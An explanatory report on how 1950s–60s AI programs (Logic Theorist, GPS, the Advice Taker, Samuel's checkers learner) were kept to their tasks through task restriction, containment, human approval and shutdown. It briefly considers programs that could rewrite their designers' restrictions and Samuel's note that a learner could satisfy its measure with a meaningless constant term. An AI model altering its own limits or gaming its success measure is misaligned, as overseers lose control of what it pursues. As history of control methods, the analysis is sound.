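# Keeping early AI programs to their assigned tasks, and whether that was thought safe enough

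## What early AI programs were, and four ways of limiting them

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers, most of them in the United States, wrote the early artificial intelligence (AI) programs to do things that seem to take intelligence in a person, such as proving theorems, playing board games and getting better with practice. Two of the best known are the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in symbolic logic, and a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Each could do only the task its designer had set, so the Logic Theorist could not play checkers.

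A program that can only play checkers has few ways to hurt anyone, so the narrowness of early AI programs can look like a safety measure in hindsight. It is harder to say whether their designers intended it as one, or whether people at the time thought it was enough.

### The machines

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so giving it a new job means loading new instructions. Earlier data-processing machines were programmed with external plugboards, according to The National CIO Review's *Tech Time Travel*, so a new job meant new wiring. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described loading their own program, the Logic Theorist (LT), and pushing the start button, after which the computer "to all intents and purposes, is LT". An hour later, with a different deck of cards, the same computer could be working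 on the design of a rocket engine. The hardware put almost no restriction on the task, so any restriction had to come from the program.

These computers were expensive and unreliable, and they had little memory. The IBM 701, the company's first production computer, rented for about $16,000 a month, and Columbia University's *IBM 701 Defense Calculator* reports that 19 were built. According to IBM's history of the 700 series, the machine could do about 16,000 additions a second, and its fast memory held the equivalent of 20,000 digits. The JOHNNIAC, on which Newell and colleagues ran the Logic Theorist, had 4,096 words of fast storage, or about 20 kilobytes, and its slower magnetic drums held a little over twice that. Ryckman (1983), in *The IBM 701 computer at the General Motors Research Laboratories*, recalled an average of three and a half hours between failures as an excellent record.

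In 1954 programmers usually came to the machine room and operated the control console themselves, some well and some barely competently, according to the Computer History Museum's *Operating Systems at Conception*. The first operating system for the IBM 704, the 701's successor for scientific work, went into production in 1956 and was meant to get more jobs through the machine in a day. Separate equipment copied punched cards onto tape beforehand and printed the results from tape afterwards, as the IT History Society's *Robert L. Patrick* records. Fisk recalled in *Programming With Punched Cards* that each card held one instruction and a box held about two thousand cards, and that nobody liked carrying a second box, so the box became a limit on the length of a program.

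The output of early AI programs was mostly printed on paper. When the Logic Theorist found a proof, the computer printed it on a long strip. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) explains that Samuel's program showed its moves on the console lights and listed them on a printer, and that its opponent answered by setting switches or feeding in punched cards. The main exception in this period was SAGE, the American air defence system, whose computers took in radar data directly and helped direct interceptor aircraft.

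### Heuristics, and what "learning" meant

A computer can solve a problem that has many possible answers in two broad ways. An exhaustive method tries every possibility in a fixed order. Given enough time, it will find a solution if one exists, but it can take too long. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move. At three choices every billionth of a second, far faster than any machine he had, that would take about 10^21 centuries. In logic, Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive procedure they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

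A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens such a search without guaranteeing a solution. A checkers program might look further ahead when a capture is pending and stop early when the position is quiet. This usually saves a great deal of work with no loss, but it occasionally misses the winning move. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) drew a then-new contrast between their heuristic methods and the "systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation".

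Heuristics made a program's behavior hard to predict. Newell and colleagues knew exactly what was in the computer's memory at the start, because they had put it there, but they could not say in advance everything the program would do. They could have worked it out in principle, but detailed predictions required a person to carry out the program by hand. So a designer could completely define the limits of a task and still be surprised by what the program did within them.

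"Learning" meant something more modest here than a modern reader might assume. Newell and colleagues used what they called the customary definition, a "more or less lasting change in the response" to the same stimulus when it recurs. Quite simple changes meet this definition. The Logic Theorist added each theorem it proved to its stored list and could use it in later proofs. Samuel's program saved board positions with their scores, and another version adjusted the weights (stored numbers) that set how much each feature of a position counted. In both programs, experience changed records or numbers but not the instructions the designers had written. One variant of the Logic Theorist came to favour theorems that had been useful before, but its stock of methods did not change.

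Samuel knew of a more open-ended alternative, which he called the "Neural-Net Approach". It starts from a randomly connected network and trains it by reward and punishment, and he expected it to lead in time to general-purpose learning machines. His own approach was to build the equivalent of an organised network designed "to learn only certain specific things". He chose it because it was far more efficient and could be done with the computers of 1959, and he accepted that it would need reprogramming for every new application. His explanation is about as clear a statement as the period offers that an AI program was narrow for practical reasons.

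### Four limits

"Keeping a program to its task" can mean several different arrangements, and a checkers program is enough to show how four of them differ.

| Limit | Meaning | In a checkers program |
|---|---|---|
| Task restriction | Limiting what a program is built to do, through its goal, its representation of the problem and its permitted operations | The program has a board, the legal moves and a way of scoring positions to work with |
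| Containment | Limiting what a program can reach or affect, whatever it is trying to do | The computer drives some lights and a printer, and has no other connection to the outside |
| Human approval | The machine proposes, and a person must decide before anything happens | Someone reads the proposed move and chooses whether to play it |
| Shutdown | Stopping the machine while it is running | An operator halts the computer from the console |

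Each limit can change while the others stay the same. Suppose an engineer connects the checkers program to a mechanical arm that moves pieces on a real board. The task restriction is unchanged, because the program still considers only legal moves, but the containment is weaker, because the arm can hit a bystander while making a legal move. If the engineer then removes the arm and loads a different program, the restriction to checkers is gone, but the containment is as good as it was before the arm was added, because the new program can only print and flash lights, whatever it computes.

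With human approval, the program gets the arm back but must wait before each move until a person presses a button. This is only as reliable as that person's attention. With shutdown, the program doesn't wait for approval, but a person can stop it with an off switch. The switch helps only if somebody is watching, sees what is wrong and reaches it before the arm has finished.

Samuel's real program was more complicated than the table shows. A person had to move the pieces on any physical checkerboard, but that person did not approve the moves. The program made its chosen move in its own record of the game and then reported it, so the person only copied the move onto the board. Samuel also had a mode for following published games between masters, in which the program reported its own choice of move and then made the move in the book. This looks more like approval, since the program proposes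 a move and the book determines which one is played, but no person decides at the time.

Stopping has similar borderline cases. The checkers program conceded when its look-ahead showed a loss, and the Logic Theorist stopped after searching for a while without success. Neither counts as shutdown, because the designer wrote the stopping rule into the program as part of the task. Samuel could also step in by hand to change how far the checkers program looked ahead, or to return the learning to an earlier state when it had plainly gone wrong. He mentions this power to correct the machine, which an off switch would not give him, as a convenience of running experiments.

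### Sufficient against what?

Whether such limits were "safe enough" depends on which harm is being considered, which machine is involved, and who is judging.

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, sorted people's fears about computers into three kinds. Computers might cause intolerable unemployment. They might become so intelligent that they pushed people into an inferior place in the world. Or their neat, clean decisions might tempt people to hand over choices they ought to make themselves, including moral and social ones.

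Task restriction has a different effect on each of these. It does nothing to prevent unemployment, since a program that handles only payroll is well suited to replacing a payroll clerk. It looks more effective against machines that surpass people, at least for as long as people keep building narrow ones. It may make matters worse where the third fear is concerned. Burck reported the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated, and that this did not matter in technical work but mattered a great deal in social, military or moral decisions. He also passed on an example from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had written on the subject in *Science*. A routine calculation plots the route of a new highway from physical factors and leaves out whether the road will be ugly. The result is flawed because the program kept to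 its task, which did not include the road's appearance.

A judgement about safety depends on the machine as much as on the harm. A judgement about a checkers program on a rented computer with a printer does not apply to a computer that helps direct aircraft. The same article reported a worry that the people nominally in charge of such a computer would have no time to decide. Nor does a judgement about an existing machine apply to a predicted one. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and it would be odd to assess the limits on such a machine by looking at Samuel's checkers program.

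"Safe" could also mean different things to a designer assessing his own program, a psychologist assessing how managers will use it and a journalist writing for those managers. Burck found AI researchers disagreeing "widely and acrimoniously", even over what they had already achieved. He reassured readers that a company that let a machine make its decisions would soon lose to smarter competitors. That may be a fair point about companies, but it doesn't address the risk of an air force doing the same.

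### Reading old papers for safety

The terms for the four limits were adopted later, for convenience. Neither Samuel nor Newell and colleagues sorted their work this way, and readers can easily find "safety features" in their papers that these researchers would not have recognised.

Many of the limits came from shortages of memory and machine time. Samuel's program never looked more than 20 moves ahead, counting both sides, because at that point the memory set aside for look-ahead was full. He usually limited the search to about 30 seconds a move because longer searches used too much machine time. He did not want these limits, and he used every resource of the IBM 704 and various programming tricks to extend them. Where a paper gives enough detail, one can test whether a limit was a shortage by asking what the designer would have done with ten times the memory. Samuel would very probably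 have searched deeper and stored more positions, since he estimated that noticeably improving the middle game would take a library at least 20 times the size of the 53,000 positions he had. Newell and colleagues were already working on new forms of learning for the Logic Theorist.

Samuel also had practical reasons for choosing checkers. Games lack many of the complications of real-life problems, and checkers has simpler rules than chess, which let him concentrate more on learning.

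Samuel's 1959 paper does not discuss danger, but this doesn't show whether he was worried about it. He opened the paper by saying that it was not the place to discuss the philosophical aspects of machine learning. In a footnote he called some of these aspects profound and referred the reader to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book about how anyone can justify generalising from past cases. He was setting aside the philosophy of induction. The next year, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* that learning machines could escape their makers' control, Samuel answered him in print.

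An accidental limit can still be useful. A computer connected only to a printer was contained, even if nobody had thought about containment. But its designer had not judged this containment to be adequate, and he had no particular reason to keep it once something better than a printer became available.

### Timeline, 1950 to 1976

- 1950: Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think; Claude Shannon's on programming a computer to play chess
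- 1952: the first IBM 701; Samuel's first working checkers program
- 1955: Samuel's first checkers program with learning, shown on television in February 1956
- 1956: Newell and Simon's report on the Logic Theorist, dated 12 July
- 1957: Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957)
- 1958: the first SAGE sector in operation
- 1959: Samuel's checkers paper; a published report on the General Problem Solver, the Logic Theorist's more general successor
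- 1960: the exchange between Wiener and Samuel in *Science*
- 1964: Burck's article in *Fortune*
- 1966: Joseph Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA, his conversation program
- 1973: Butler Lampson's note on the confinement problem, the question of how to stop a program from passing on data it has been lent
- 1975: the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for Newell and Simon
- 1976: Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*

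## Heuristic search: limits set by the problem the program was given

The Logic Theorist was kept to its task by a short list of logical formulas and four methods for working on them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed the program with Cliff Shaw, who got it running on the computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Newell had come across heuristics as a student, in a course taught by the mathematician George Polya, who wrote about how people find proofs (Laird and Rosenbloom, *The Research of Allen Newell*, 1992).

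### From axioms to a proof

The program started with five axioms, which are formulas that a logician accepts without proof. They came from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A person supplied one more formula, the target, and the program looked for a chain of permitted steps connecting it to the axioms. It mostly worked backward from the target, using these methods:

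- Substitution: find a stored formula that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a stored formula of the form "A implies B" and make A the new target.
- Forward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a stored "A implies B" and make "B implies C" the new target.
- Backward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a stored "B implies C" and make "A implies B" the new target.

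The first theorem in the program's main test was "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". One axiom has the form "(A or A) implies A". Putting not-p in place of A gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the left-hand side means "p implies not-p", and substitution alone proves the theorem. For harder theorems, the program generated new targets, then further targets from those. It stopped when it could connect a target to a formula it already had, and otherwise reported failure.

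The test consisted of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, in the book's order. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, Newell and colleagues reported that the program proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step in the proof. They attributed most of the 14 failures to the computer running out of time or memory. They knew that the program's methods could never prove one of the 14, and they suspected the same of another.

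In a follow-up experiment, Newell and colleagues erased the theorems that the program had proved and asked it again to prove theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p". With the earlier theorems in memory it had found a proof in about ten minutes, but now it failed. When they put back a single earlier theorem, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. The experimenters had changed the practical limit on what the program could prove just by editing a list of formulas, without changing its methods.

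### The General Problem Solver

Newell and colleagues called a program like this "highly specific", and a new kind of situation required modifying it. They tried to avoid this with their next major program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They presented it at an international conference on information processing in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month.

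GPS works on any problem that someone can describe in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns certain objects into other objects, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in logic they are formulas and rules of inference. GPS also needs a list of the possible differences between two objects, such as having the same parts in a different order, and a table of connections that links each difference to the operators that can affect it.

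The main heuristic is means-ends analysis. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a goal in its own right. That leads him to a repair shop, and from there to a telephone. GPS follows the same pattern:

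1. Compare the current object with the desired one and find the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator in the table that can reduce this difference.
3. If the operator fits the current object, apply it. If it does not, set up a subgoal of changing the object until it fits.
4. Compare again, and repeat until the two objects are identical or nothing promising is left to try.

The logic version of GPS in Computers and Automation has twelve operators and six kinds of difference, ranked by importance. In one example, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

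| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operator applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" | (not-P implies Q) and R |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | The left part has "implies" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B" | (P or Q) and R |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" | (Q or P) and R |

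In the second row, A stands for not-P, so "not-A" is "not-not-P", which GPS shortens to P.

The table leaves out a failed attempt at the second step, where GPS first found a different operator, which rewrites an "or" using "and" and "not". The expression contained no "or", so GPS would first have had to change the "implies", which was the difficulty it was already trying to remove. GPS rejected this subgoal because it was no easier than the one above it, and went on to the next operator in the table. It set up sixteen goals altogether to find these three steps.

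Newell, Shaw and Simon also worked through a trigonometric identity, (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals. The goal types and methods were the same as for logic, but the objects, operators and connections were specific to trigonometry.

### What the permitted operators guarantee

For programs like these, let s₀ be the starting state, and let R be the set containing s₀ and every state that some finite sequence of permitted operators can produce from it. The program starts in R, and applying a permitted operator to a state in R gives another state in R, so the program can never derive a state outside R. Some of GPS's logic operators combine two expressions into a third, so for those problems a "state" must mean the whole collection of expressions obtained so far.

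The definition of GPS's first type of goal already contains this limit. The goal is to find a "way to transform" one object into another, which Computers and Automation defines as applying a sequence of operators from the task environment (the description of the problem that GPS receives). This definition sets what counts as a solution, and Newell, Shaw and Simon did not present it as a safeguard.

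Heuristics affect which part of R the program explores, but they cannot add anything to R. This holds even for GPS's planning method, which temporarily ignores some of the rules. When planning, GPS throws away details such as the order of symbols and the difference between "and" and "or". It solves the simplified problem and then tries the same steps on the original. In the paper's example, the first plan looked fine in the simplified version but failed with the full operators, and the second plan worked. A bad plan wastes time, but it cannot produce an invalid proof, because GPS still has to carry out every step with the real operators.

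Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in elementary plane geometry used a diagram for a similar purpose. If a statement was clearly false in the diagram, the program could drop it without trying to prove it. A footnote in the GPS paper cites this as a very powerful use of an auxiliary problem. Here too the diagram only guided the search, and the proof had to follow from the permitted rules.

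Even when restricted to R, GPS can reach infinitely many expressions, because one of its logic operators turns any expression A into "A or X", where X can be any expression. But each of the twelve rules is a valid form of inference when properly applied, so everything GPS can reach follows logically from what it was given. Checking the twelve rules therefore provides a strong guarantee about infinitely many outputs that nobody has looked at, and the guarantee holds however clever the search becomes.

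The General Problem Solver (GPS) can take only actions that its operators can express. It cannot phone a repair shop while simplifying a trigonometric expression, because no sequence of algebraic steps amounts to a phone call. This assumes that the code and hardware work as described, since a programming error could change the computer's memory in ways that no listed operator would.

The argument applies much less to consequences. Suppose an engineer uses a theorem prover to check that a bridge design meets a formal specification, and the specification contains the wrong figure for the weight of a lorry. The bridge can collapse even if the proof is valid. The program has stayed within its permitted steps, and the harm comes from what a person did with the result. An accurate description can also leave something out, as in the highway calculation that ignored whether the road would be ugly.

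Designers can set the limits of a program's search without foreseeing its output. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the Logic Theorist found a proof of one theorem that was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. Its designers wrote this up with the program listed as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined the article. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* identifies the theorem as 2.85 and says the proof exceeded the inventors' expectations. Theorem 2.85 comes after the first 52 in the chapter, so the proof was probably not part of the main test. In any case, the proof was in the reachable set once the designers chose the axioms and rules.

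A further difficulty is that R depends on a particular description of a problem, and Simon later questioned how often real problems come with a complete one. In the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Simon (1973) argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that many problems people treat as well structured are better regarded as ill structured. He concluded optimistically that AI would need no new kinds of problem-solving process to handle the ill-structured ones. But if a program has to fill in part of the problem as it goes along, nobody can write down the set of possible results at the start, so the reachable set is harder to rely on as a limit.

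### When the task became an input

The Logic Theorist's heuristics were closely tied to its subject matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon separated the two in GPS and justified calling it "general" on that basis. Its core consists of the goal types and methods, and whoever sets up the problem supplies the objects, operators and differences. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a textbook on AI programming, describes the ambition as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it.

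The reachable-set argument still holds for GPS, but the user, rather than the designer, decides what the set contains. The designer of the Logic Theorist could examine its rules and say something about everything it would ever prove, while the designer of GPS could say only that it would stay within the operators it received. If a user supplied the rules of algebra, GPS did algebra, but it had no way of judging whether the operators it was given were sensible.

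Newell, Shaw and Simon gave an extreme example of this in Computers and Automation, although they used it to show how widely their scheme applied. They pointed out that writing a computer program is itself a problem of this kind. The objects are the possible contents of the computer's memory, and the operators are the instructions that change those contents. The problem is to find a sequence of instructions that takes the memory from one specified condition to another. Given this problem, GPS would still choose only among permitted operators, but those would be everything the computer can do, so the limit would provide almost no protection. Protection would have to come from something else, such as limits on what the computer was connected to, or a person who read the program before running it.

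In practice GPS never came close to this. It could handle simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, but according to a textbook extract published by Taylor & Francis, it did not scale up because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described problem solving as a battle between methods of selection and an exponentially expanding space of possibilities. That expansion restricted GPS more effectively than anything in its design. But a faster computer or a better heuristic would weaken the restriction, and the purpose of the research was to find better heuristics.

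John McCarthy, then at MIT, proposed a different route to generality at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. His Advice Taker, described in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. People instructed ordinary programs by giving them commands to execute in order, but they would also be able to instruct the Advice Taker by telling it facts, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. The program would draw for itself a wide range of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew, which is how McCarthy defined common sense.

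The program's conclusions would be either statements or commands, and it would carry out any command it deduced. McCarthy's main example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport and whose car is at home. From facts about walking, driving and distances, the program should work out that he ought to walk to the car and then drive.

In ordinary logic, a new premise never makes an old conclusion underivable, so adding a fact either enlarges the set of possible conclusions or leaves it unchanged. A person who adds one harmless-looking fact could therefore make a new command derivable, and might need several steps of deduction to notice. Something similar happened when experimenters put a single theorem back into the Logic Theorist's memory, except that here some of the new conclusions would trigger actions.

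The actions McCarthy mentioned were modest: printing sentences, moving them between lists and restarting the deduction on those lists. As long as the designers kept to a short list like that, the program could conclude that someone should drive to the airport but could not start a car. Safety now depended on limiting what the program could do with its conclusions, rather than what it could derive, which is closer to containment than to task restriction. McCarthy also planned for people to communicate with the system through display devices and manual intervention. A person could presumably have used these to correct the program, but McCarthy did not propose that anyone should have to approve its actions.

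### Programs that change themselves, and the question of safety

These researchers openly discussed wanting their programs to improve themselves. Newell and Shaw described the Logic Theorist as a system that "modifies some of its processes in the light of experience". GPS's designers had filled in its table of connections by hand, but they thought it would not be difficult to write a program that let GPS work out the connections from its lists of operators and differences. For example, if an operator swaps the two sides of an expression, comparing its input with its output is enough to show that it affects order.

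They considered this a small beginning. GPS received very little information about each subject, and they expected that beyond a certain point most of its heuristics would be for discovering more heuristics for particular subjects. In trigonometry it ought to learn to "reduce everything to sines and cosines", as a teacher might advise. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) went further and considered how GPS could be set to work on finding a good set of differences for itself.

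A program can learn which operator to try first, or which differences matter most, without changing its reachable set R. It searches R more efficiently and may now find solutions that used to take too much computation, but it has gained no new operators. R is no longer fixed if the program can alter the operators or the description of the problem.

McCarthy wanted to go further than the designers of GPS. He listed five features that he thought a system would need to reach human-level intelligence. One was that all aspects of its behaviour except the most routine should be improvable, including the improving mechanism itself. He also wanted every behaviour to be representable inside the system, so that it could program in a general-purpose language or do something equivalent. He did not say that the system's purpose, or any limit on it, should stay fixed. Taken literally, his list describes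 a program that could change the restrictions its designer gave it. The Advice Taker was only meant to be a step towards this, and it was still a proposal at the time of the Teddington conference.

*The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958), by Newell, Shaw and Simon, treated creativity as a kind of problem solving, distinguished by novelty, unconventionality, persistence and difficulty in formulating the problem. A program can produce something novel without leaving its reachable set, as the Logic Theorist's proof shows. But a program that formulated its own problem would be setting its own limits, because it would choose the states and operators. The Logic Theorist's designers had made those choices themselves.

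None of these papers discussed these limits as a question of safety. The GPS paper ends with five matters it says it had not treated adequately: additional goals and methods, learning, programming languages, the evaluation of goals, and the amount of trial and error that its tidy examples left out. The worry was that the program would not solve enough problems. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's objection to the Advice Taker was also about whether it would work. When McCarthy presented it, Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked and asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the ones relevant to a particular deduction. Simon was already saying in public that there were machines that think, learn and create.

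The designers also had little reason to value narrowness for its own sake. They saw logic and chess as ways to gain fundamental knowledge that others could apply elsewhere, and Computers and Automation records their hope that GPS might manage the common-sense thinking that gets most people through the day. Loosening the restriction to one subject was a research goal, and the papers don't suggest that anything would need to replace that restriction.

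Howard Aiken, the Harvard computer pioneer who presided over the Paris conference, did raise the subject of responsibility. He told the opening session that opportunity and power brought "responsibility for the wise application of computer ideas for the public interest". In the summary that Computers and Automation printed in the same issue as the GPS paper, Aiken addressed this duty to the people attending and did not mention restricting what their programs should be able to do.

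## Samuel's checkers program: learning with a fixed goal

When the Logic Theorist completed a proof, it had clearly succeeded. A checkers program gets an equally clear result only at the end of a game, but long before then it has to choose between positions without knowing which of them wins. Arthur Samuel's program learned to choose better by changing the formula it used to score positions. This creates a risk that the theorem provers did not face, because a program that can rewrite its own measure of success may keep getting better at something its designer never asked for.

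Samuel dealt with this by fixing one term of the formula himself. He had also picked a problem whose goal was easy to fix. He wanted a test problem to have, among other features, a definite goal, at least one intermediate goal that clearly helps towards it, and definite, known rules. He noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Checkers has all three features. A player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move, and having more pieces usually helps.

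### How the program chose a move

The program tried out each legal move on a stored copy of the board, then each possible reply, then its own answers to those. Samuel measured this look-ahead in ply, where a ply of 2 means one move by the machine and one expected reply. In the opening the program usually looked at least three ply ahead. It stopped there only if no capture had just been made, none was coming next and no exchange was on offer. From ply 5 it continued only while the next move was a capture, and from ply 11 it stopped following even those lines if one side was ahead by more than two kings. Waiting until an exchange was over made sense because counting pieces in the middle of one gives a misleading total.

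Suppose Samuel's program has two moves to choose from. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to positions scoring +6 or −4 for the program. After the second, they lead to +2 or +1. The program assumed that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the machine, so it would value the first move at −4 and the second at +1, and play the second. It applied this procedure, called minimax, backward from the furthest positions it had examined, one level at a time. The resulting score for the current position was the "backed-up" score.

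The scores at the far end came from the scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of board features:

Score = P + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

P is the piece advantage. Each x compares the two sides on some other feature, such as how many squares a side can move to, and each c is a weight, which can be positive or negative. Samuel explained that if the program could look far enough ahead, it would only need to check whether the machine was still in the game, a phrase he owed to John McCarthy. Since it usually couldn't look that far, it used piece advantage as a substitute for winning, and the other features helped when neither side was about to gain a piece.

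### Rote learning

Samuel's simpler method of learning did not change the formula. For these experiments he chose four terms: piece advantage, denying squares to the opponent, mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement. He compared several sets of weights by having the program follow published games between masters. At each move he counted the legal moves that the program ranked below the master's choice (L) and above it (H), and calculated (L − H)/(L + H). The worst set scored about 0.2 and the one he adopted about 0.6, so with the adopted weights the program ranked about four moves below the master's choice for every one it ranked above.

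The program saved positions from its games together with their backed-up scores. If a later three-ply search ended at a saved position, the program used the saved score instead of calculating a new one. That score already included three ply of look-ahead, so the new result reflected six. The program could save this result too and use it to look further ahead in another game.

At first this produced a program that could be winning but make no progress. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so a program that has stored them all scores every move the same. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly each time it passed back up a level. A quick win then scored higher than a slow one, and a distant loss higher than an immediate one. He called this a sense of direction and said several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

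To discard positions it rarely used, the program also gave each stored position an age, which rose at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. It deleted any position that reached a maximum age. After many games, some against itself, some against people and some taken from books, the program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice".

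Rote learning could not change what the program was aiming for. It gave the program a deeper estimate of the same score.

### Alpha and Beta

The second method, which Samuel called generalization, changed the formula. The program chose 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and computed piece advantage separately. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta came out ahead, Alpha received a black mark. Alpha also played the games against people.

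To adjust its formula in the middle of a game, Alpha needed some sign of whether its scores were right. It got one as follows:

1. Score the current position with the formula, without a deep search, and save the result.
2. Move, and wait for the opponent's reply.
3. Look ahead from the new position and compute its backed-up score.
4. Subtract the saved score from the backed-up score. The difference is delta.

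If the saved score was +3 and the later one is +7, delta is +4. The earlier position was probably better than the formula indicated, so the terms that contributed positively to its score should have had more weight. If delta is negative, those terms probably should have had less weight.

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this, because he could measure the formula's performance only with the formula he was trying to improve. His solution relied on the formula mattering less the further ahead the program looked. If the search reaches a capture, even a crude formula is enough to identify a good position. Over several moves, a rough measure could therefore correct the finer judgements the program had to make at each move.

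Alpha did not change the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation coefficient C, a running record of how often the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. After each move it calculated a new value, C′:

C′ = C − (C ± 1)/N

The sign inside the brackets is minus when the signs agree and plus when they disagree. N stands for the number of times the program has used the term, with some deliberate distortions. A new term starts with C = 0 and N = 16, as though the program had already tried it sixteen times and found no connection. If its sign agrees with delta on the first move, then

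C′ = 0 − (0 − 1)/16 = 1/16 = 0.0625.

If N had been the true count of 1, C′ would have reached its maximum of 1 after a single move. If the signs disagree on the next move, C falls to 0.0625 − 1.0625/16, or about −0.004. The program used 16 for N until the count reached 32, then 32 until it reached 64, and so on, up to a maximum of 256. The cap let recent experience outweigh the distant past. The program doubled the adjustment if delta reflected a change in the balance of pieces, and quadrupled it if delta was so large that the game was almost certainly won or lost.

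The program then used the correlations to set the weights. It gave the term with the highest correlation a fixed maximum weight and the rest smaller powers of two. A negative correlation reversed a term's sign. After 42 games in the later series of tests, the top term, a combination of mobility and control of the centre, had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸. The twelfth term had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2⁴.

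After each move, the program marked the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. The reserve list held 22 terms and the program made one replacement every eight moves on average, so a rejected term became active again after about 176 moves.

Samuel conceded that having the program pick terms from a supplied list might seem much too simple, and that it ought to generate them for itself, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to do that. He could not program some of the concepts that checkers experts appeared to use because he had not been able to define them.

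### The term that learning could not change

Alpha could therefore change most of what went into its score, but several things stayed outside its control.

| Part of the program | Could learning change it? |
|---|---|
| The rules of checkers | No |
| The test for the end of the game (one side cannot move) | No |
| Piece advantage, including its sign | No |
| The list of 38 other terms | No, though Samuel could edit it |
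| Which 16 of these terms were active | Yes |
| The weights and signs of the active terms | Yes |

The third row matters most here. Samuel wrote that the experimenter must fix the sign of piece advantage, which was "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". In this report, "task-defining term" means any part of a program's measure of success that the designer fixes and learning cannot change.

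He added that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the object is to lose one's pieces, and that learning would only make it better at this. A toy example with two possible moves shows why. Each side starts with eight men, and a man counts 2 and a king 3, in line with Samuel's ratio. Move A captures one of the opponent's men. Move B offers one of the program's own men, which the opponent must take because captures are compulsory.

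| Move | Men afterwards (program, opponent) | Score with the normal sign | Score with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: capture a man | 8, 7 | 16 − 14 = +2 | −2 |
| B: give a man away | 7, 8 | 14 − 16 = −2 | +2 |

The program plays A with the normal sign and B with the reversed sign. In both cases, the search picks the highest score and assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest. With the reversed sign, this means assuming that the opponent is also trying to lose pieces.

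The learning is reversed in the same way. Suppose a new term counts how many of the program's men are exposed to capture, and in some position it contributes positively to the score. A few moves later, one of those men is lost. In the normal game the score falls and delta is negative, so the signs disagree and the term's correlation drops from 0 to −1/8 (the usual 1/16, doubled because a piece came off the board). In the reversed game the loss raises the score, and the correlation rises to +1/8. Over many games the first program learns to protect its men and the second learns to expose them, and both are learning correctly given the sign they started with.

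A fixed term therefore keeps the program from drifting away from its goal, but it doesn't protect against a designer who sets the wrong goal. The program will then pursue that goal with growing skill. Samuel said that a programmer who did not know the right sign for the term could find it by testing, but the tests would help only someone who already knew what counted as winning.

Samuel gave another reason for the fixed term in footnote 18. He had described the learning as an attempt to make the score of the current position match the score calculated further ahead, and argued that a closer match meant better play. In the footnote he conceded "a logical fallacy in this argument", because the program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as a count of the squares on the board.

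A formula that counted only the squares on the board would give every position the same score, because there are always 64. Delta, the difference between the current score and the later one, would be zero on every move, and the program would have no basis for preferring one move to another. Samuel said that forcing the formula to include piece advantage, P, prevents this. The score then has to change when a piece comes off the board, and the other terms can keep delta small only by predicting that change.

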